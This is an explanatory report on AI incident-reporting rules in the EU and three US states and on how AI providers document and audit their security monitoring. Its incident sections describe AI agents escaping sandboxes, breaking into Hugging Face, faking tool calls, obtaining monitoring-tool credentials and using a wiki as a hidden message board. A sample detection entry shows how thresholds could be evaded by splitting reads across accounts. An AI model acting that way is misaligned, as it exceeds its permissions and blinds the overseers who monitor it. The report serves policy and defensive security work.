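Suppose an intruder used the service account for the 03:00 reads, but egress records show that nothing left the provider's network. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. A read can therefore count as exfiltration, and a cautious signatory would report it within five days. A company that has not signed could argue that none of the harms in Article 3(49) occurred. Signatories could too, because the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. None of the three states would require a report, since nobody was hurt.

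If the provider then confirms that the weights were stolen, but knows of no harm, the case for reporting under the Code becomes much stronger. The provider still doesn't have to report in the three states, even if the model cost more than $1 billion to train. Property damage counts there only if it arises from something the model did, and here a person took the files. The provider's duty to report in those states could begin later if it learns that someone has used the stolen model to injure people.

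Other laws may still apply to the theft. EU data-protection law generally requires a report within 72 hours if a breach of personal data puts people at risk. US listed companies have four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judge it material to investors.

During a test, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's system. The Code explicitly includes cyberattacks among serious breaches. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. However, legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

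In the three states, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage would count only under the deception clause. Some of OpenAI's agents faked tool calls in their transcripts, which might qualify. The exception for tests would not obviously apply, because the test was designed to elicit break-ins rather than deception. But OpenAI would have to report it only if the deception subverted the company's controls or monitoring, which OpenAI disputes, and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, so a company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

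### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". For example, an agent might try to leave its test environment and fail because the network blocks the connection. Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but they include data on them in a serious incident report if a pattern of near misses seems connected to that incident.

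Near misses are valuable because they are more common than the incidents they resemble. If a network control stops 19 of 20 escape attempts, the provider has on average 19 near misses to learn from for each escape. A rise from two blocked attempts a month to 20 would be a clear warning even if no attempt succeeded. But the count also rises when the provider runs more tests or installs better sensors, so the provider has to compare it with the number of runs.

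Pilots and air traffic controllers have voluntarily sent such reports to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes the names before using them. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that the person reported within ten days. The four sets of rules described here offer AI providers no equivalent, so a company gains little legal protection by voluntarily reporting a near miss.

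### Sharing with other companies

A confidential report to a regulator does not warn other potential victims. The three states exempt these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual totals. California may pass reports to other government bodies but must consider the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The Code does not require anyone to alert other providers.

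Companies therefore rely on voluntary channels. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies outside the forum have no right to this information. MITRE also collects AI incident reports and shares anonymised versions with contributors.

In many industries, companies exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. The US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts voluntary reports from AI companies and has published a guide to what the reports should contain.

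Companies that send a warning commonly add a Traffic Light Protocol label, which sets how widely recipients may share the information. "Red" restricts it to the named recipients, and "clear" allows publication.

Reporting an incident quickly matters more than reporting it completely. If Hugging Face had waited to identify the attacker before disclosing the July attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the attack to its own agents.

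Legal worries slow this exchange. Competitors that share security information may fear accusations of collusion. A 2015 US law protected companies from some lawsuits over sharing cyber threat information, but Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025 and at first revived it only temporarily that November. Lawyers will hesitate to approve a sharing agreement if the protection may expire before the next incident.

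### How low the threshold should be

Supporters of a low threshold argue that authorities should hear about danger before anyone gets hurt. This argument is strongest for stolen weights, because nobody can recall the copies. If authorities learn of the theft at once, they can warn likely targets, look for the thief and ask other providers to check for the same intruder. Under the state definition, they may not hear of it until the stolen model has contributed to an injury.

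Opponents worry that regulators would receive too many trivial reports to handle. Under EU data-protection law, which has a low reporting threshold, the law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025. But that law covers millions of organisations, while the chairs who drafted the Code's security chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. If 15 providers each reported one suspicious access to weights a week, the AI Office would receive 780 reports a year, which a small team could read.

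The worry about too many reports is more justified for misuse. OpenAI acts against thousands of accounts a week, and a separate report on each would be almost useless. Regulators would learn more from regular totals and a few detailed examples.

Companies also fear that a report will be used against them. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to data-protection law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but cautions that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. A root cause analysis that lists failed safeguards would help anyone suing the provider, and an exemption from public-records requests does not necessarily prevent the analysis from being used in court.

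Failing to report can also lead to a fine. EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A first fine is therefore at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, so some might prefer the fine to the publicity of reporting.

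A low reporting threshold can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching old transcripts, and a company that feared the consequences of reporting could choose not to search. One way to reduce this problem is to require a brief confidential notice for any confirmed unauthorised access to weights, and to promise lenient treatment for problems that a company finds and reports itself.

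### Reports filed so far

The clearest confirmed case is the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contrasts it with two other episodes that OpenAI did not formally report.

One case involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report.

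The other involved DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits there and used the site as a message board, according to the researchers cited in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported this case. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* and ABC Color linked the report to DseWiki, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier did not name the incident in his quoted remarks, and he declined to say when the report arrived. He may have meant the report on Hugging Face, which would explain the contradiction.

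Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for faster reporting. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for standards on when and how to disclose such incidents, which the company hopes other developers can also use.

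The AI Office also requests information from companies directly, in addition to receiving their reports. By 1 September it had sent formal requests to more than 30 providers. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny, these requests were made because the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The requests do not establish whether Anthropic filed a formal incident report.

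Outsiders can also report concerns. The AI Office has an anonymous tool for people who work with providers and a separate complaints procedure for companies that build on providers' models. California, New York and Illinois provide for reports from the public. These channels matter because independent researchers, not OpenAI, brought the RubyGems and DseWiki episodes to public attention.

Nothing comparable is known about reports in the United States. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

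## How providers document their monitoring

Regulators, auditors and customers learn about a provider's monitoring mostly from documents the provider writes. The most detailed ones stay inside the security team, and each wider group of readers usually gets less detail.

| Document | Main readers | What it contains | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of log sources | Security engineers | Every system that produces records, its owner, and how long the records last | It omits systems that someone set up without telling the security team |
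| Map of detections to attack techniques | Security engineers | Which rule should catch which technique | A rule counts as coverage even if nobody has tested it |
| Response procedures | Analysts and on-call staff | What to do after each kind of alert, and who may halt a run | Staff change jobs and nobody updates the names |
| Test results | Security managers | Rehearsed attacks, alerts raised, time taken | Staff repeat the easy rehearsals |
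| Control statements | Auditors | A sentence on each safeguard, with evidence that staff carry it out | The wording fits almost any practice |
| Confidential reports | Regulators | Security measures, and why the provider thinks they are enough | They describe measures without showing how well they work |
| Public safety framework | Anyone | The company's general rules for managing severe risks | It mentions "monitoring" but not which systems |
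| System card | Anyone | Tests and safeguards for one model at its launch | The safeguards change afterwards |

In the engineers' own files, the rule for the 03:00 reads might be to send an alert after 50 checkpoint parts are read in an hour. A statement for auditors might describe the same rule as "the company reviews unusual access to model weights", and a public framework might describe it as "we continuously monitor our systems". All three can be true, but only the first shows that a thief taking ten parts a night would not trigger the alert.

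The inventory matters most because no rule can search records that nobody collects. Comparing it with cloud bills is one way to find omissions, since a researcher's temporary cluster will probably appear on a bill before anyone adds it to the inventory.

The map of detections can easily overstate a provider's coverage. Suppose a provider lists 40 relevant attack techniques, has rules for 26 of them and has successfully tested detection of 12. Its coverage is 65% if untested rules count and 30% if they don't, so the map should show both figures.

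### A sample entry

The next table is an entry for the unexplained checkpoint reads, with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An account reads parts of an unreleased checkpoint outside a scheduled job |
| Source | The storage service's read log, joined with the job scheduler's records |
| Owner | Weight-security team (the storage team maintains the log) |
| Rule | Count the different parts that each account reads without a matching job |
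| Threshold | More than 50 parts in an hour, or more than 100 in 60 days |
| ATLAS techniques | Valid accounts; collection of AI artefacts |
| Response | Page the on-call analyst, who revokes the credential unless someone explains the reads within 30 minutes |
| Retention | 400 days in append-only storage |
| Last test | November 2026. Copying 400 dummy parts at once raised an alert after 4 minutes; copying ten a night raised one on the 11th night |
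| False alerts | Two a week on average since August |
| Known gaps | Reads inside a job that the intruder controls; backup copies; thefts split among accounts; periods when the scheduler's records are missing |

Engineers can use the known gaps to decide what to fix next. Here, five stolen accounts could each read 80 parts over several weeks and together take the whole checkpoint without triggering an alert. The owner could close this gap by also counting reads of each checkpoint across all accounts.

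A rehearsal's result is valid only until somebody changes the log format, the scheduler or the rule, so staff should repeat the rehearsal after each change. It also helps if someone other than the rule's owner designs the rehearsal, because the owner knows which attacks the rule can catch.

### What the EU Code requires in writing

Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers their security should withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines almost exactly as RAND defines the crime syndicates in its OC3 category. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", so a company with a very capable model may have to include state actors, though the company decides this itself.

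The signatory then writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe all its security measures and explain how they meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's. If it has replaced one of the Code's listed measures, it has to justify the replacement.

Signatories don't have to report detection rates or the results of rehearsed attacks. For tests of the model's capabilities, however, the Code requires the report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can therefore read what the model did in a test, but may have only the company's description of its monitoring alerts.

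Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. However, the Code calls for such reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that considers its own experts adequate may have no outside report to hand over.

Signatories should give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory sends an interim report first. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but can omit the security description, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the office sees that part. Signatories generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

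Commitment 10 covers further records that the AI Office can request. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after release. Security measures instead fall under a looser duty to keep track of processes and key decisions, and a company may wait until the office asks before compiling those records. To answer such a request well, a provider should keep dated copies of its detection entries, because staff will struggle to reconstruct an old threshold from memory.

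Signatories have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove details that would weaken security. CSET criticised this in 2025 for greatly reducing public scrutiny. Companies can model the public document on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code.

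### The Commission's information requests

After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, senior European Commission officials said on 31 July that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Within weeks, the AI Office was asking companies about their security practices.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, including protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. The second covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so that number doesn't show how many companies had to explain their security. Commission Executive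 Vice-President Virkkunen confirmed the requests without naming the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date seems more likely because Mätzler represents providers in such matters and 29 August was a Saturday. He adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include cybersecurity and incident reporting.

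The AI Office's requests for information are a preliminary step and do not mean that a company has broken the law. But a company can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office can then evaluate the model. Companies therefore have more reason to be precise in their answers than in a public framework. Outsiders are unlikely to see the answers, because the AI Act protects confidential business information.

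### What six companies say in public

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft of the Code with leading AI companies' published documents. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures. This suggests that the draft was close to what the industry already claimed to do. The comparison doesn't show how well companies did what they claimed, and the Commission changed the Code before adopting it.

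OpenAI's statements became much more specific after the attack on Hugging Face. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary for regulators in California and the EU, says that the company continuously monitors its environments and runs models in sandboxes with restricted egress. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May, about two days after one of its teams noticed the agents' message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

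OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered every training and inference run in which models used tools. The framework did not disclose this gap. According to the August post, the new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

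OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal settings with tools. The statement does not list the exceptions.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives two detection times. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI could not have tuned the system to it in advance, but it is one event, and OpenAI is the only source for both times.

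The table compares public statements by six companies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral describe documents from 2025. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so newer versions probably exist.

| Company and documents | Stages covered | Events named | Performance stated | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 report (2025), posts from 2026 | Stored weights, customer requests, agents in tests | Outbound transfers; jailbreaks; distillation; agents that try to escape or unexpectedly gain internet access | Filters cut the success of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% | SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 |
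| OpenAI: framework and posts from 2026 | Stored weights, training, evaluation, most deployment | Unusual staff activity; unauthorised access; data theft; attempts to defeat safeguards | Alert within 15 minutes of one real escape and about 30 minutes in a replay | SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Stored weights, deployed models | Misuse; model reasoning that could undermine human control | No detection rate | SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 for Google's cloud services |
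| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Mainly development and release decisions | Theft of a high-risk model | No detection rate | Outside experts advise on risks |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (2025) | Stored weights, customer requests | Weight theft by non-state attackers; requests about biological and chemical weapons | Aims to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | SOC 2 for business services |
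| Mistral: privacy and security pages (2025) | Customer requests | Abuse of the service | No detection rate | SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 |

The performance figures can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic's figure measures how well filters block harmful requests, OpenAI's measures speed in two cases, and xAI's is a target for refusals. None of them measures the chance of detecting a theft of weights, or how many false alerts analysts would have to read to detect one.

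Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to state its aims. It recommends "security controls and detections" that roughly match SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do. Outsiders can look up what monitoring each level should include, but they can't tell from this whether Google has reached the level it recommends.

Independent comparisons don't fill the gap. The best known, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, graded companies in 2025 on broad areas such as risk assessment and governance but did not grade security monitoring separately.

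### What certificates and audits test

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 control objectives in 18 areas.

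| Assessment | What it can show about monitoring | What it doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Staff carried out the stated controls, such as reviewing alerts, for several months | Whether the rules would catch a skilled thief |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company manages its security risks and has considered logging and monitoring | How many attacks its detectors miss |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has decided when its AI systems should log events | Whether an intruder could copy the weights |
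| AI Controls Matrix | The company's answers on logging and monitoring, among other areas | Whether the answers are true, if the company assessed itself |

Suppose an auditor picks 25 of last year's alerts and finds that analysts handled all of them properly. This is reasonable evidence that the analysts handle alerts well, although they could be mishandling up to 11% of them (at the 95% confidence level). It doesn't show whether any attacks were missed, because an attack that raised no alert can't be in the sample.

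A company can get a certificate for the service it sells to customers while leaving out its research cluster, so a reader has to check which systems the certificate covers.

OpenAI cited its SOC 2 audits and ISO/IEC 27001 certification in its May framework, about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither assessment is designed to test whether a sandbox can contain a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, so the break-in doesn't mean that the auditors made a mistake.

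Illinois will add mandatory audits of large developers from 2028. The audits' value for monitoring will depend on what the auditors examine. If they mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with a precise framework. An auditor who can have a team try to steal dummy weights would learn much more about a developer's monitoring.

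### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Unlike a list of controls, which only states what the company does, a safety case has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim about safety.

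The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. OpenAI recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, running a live monitor with a high detection rate, and having serious alerts page a person and automatically pause the run. It also recommended hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it from the monitors.

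OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. In November, the company said it had introduced safety cases. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to employees' use of a model or to its release.

For a training run, the central claim might be that staff will stop an escaping agent before it causes serious harm. The provider would then have to support five smaller claims:

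1. The monitor covers every run in which the model can use tools.
2. The records are complete, and the agent can't change them.
3. The monitor recognises an escape attempt.
4. Someone responds in time.
5. The command to stop the run works.

OpenAI has published some evidence for the last three. The monitor flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and OpenAI says its "Control Room" can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. These times add up to about 46 minutes. A thief could copy a two-terabyte checkpoint over a ten-gigabit line in 27 minutes, so on these figures monitoring alone would be too slow. If all outbound traffic were limited to 3 Mbit/s, only about 1 GB could leave in 46 minutes. The case therefore depends on the egress limit as much as on the monitor.

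A safety case should also give the number of false alerts, especially if alerts automatically pause expensive training runs. The safety case needs new evidence for each new model, since a model that writes down less of its reasoning is harder to monitor.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The main weakness is that the reviewers it names to judge the argument are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. In December, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would play.

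### How much to publish

Companies have a good reason to keep some of their monitoring secret. A thief who knows that the alarm sounds after 50 parts an hour will take 49, and the list of known gaps would help a thief even more. An agent with internet access, or a model trained on web pages, could also learn from a published description how its monitors work.

The case for publication is that outsiders can't check claims without evidence. OpenAI's May framework shows how little outsiders can learn from a general statement. Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to. Insiders often know the monitoring rules, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its monitoring tool in July, so a defence that depends on secrecy may already have failed against the people and programs with the most access.

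Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, and companies can document their monitoring in a similar way. The exact thresholds, decoys and open gaps work somewhat like keys, so a company can keep those secret. It can publish which stages it monitors, what share of runs it covers, how often it tests its detectors and the overall results without helping a thief much.

For example, a provider could state that it rehearsed 60 thefts of dummy weights in six months, detected 52 of them in a median of nine minutes, and had 11 false alerts a week. A thief would learn that some attempts succeed, but not which ones. The figures would mean little if the provider had chosen easy rehearsals, so an outside team should choose the rehearsals and confirm the results.

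Other options give full details to fewer people or release them later. Under the Code, providers give the AI Office an unredacted report. California allows developers to redact their published frameworks for security reasons, but they have to keep the full text for five years and describe and justify the redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing. A provider could also publish the hash of a confidential test report now and the report itself two years later. Anyone could then check that the provider had not rewritten the report, but not that it was accurate.

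The best compromise seems to be for providers to publish summary figures confirmed by outside testers and to disclose thresholds and monitoring gaps only to regulators and auditors. This works only if regulators and auditors have the staff and the right to test the providers' claims. Otherwise, the confidential report adds detail that no one outside the provider has checked.
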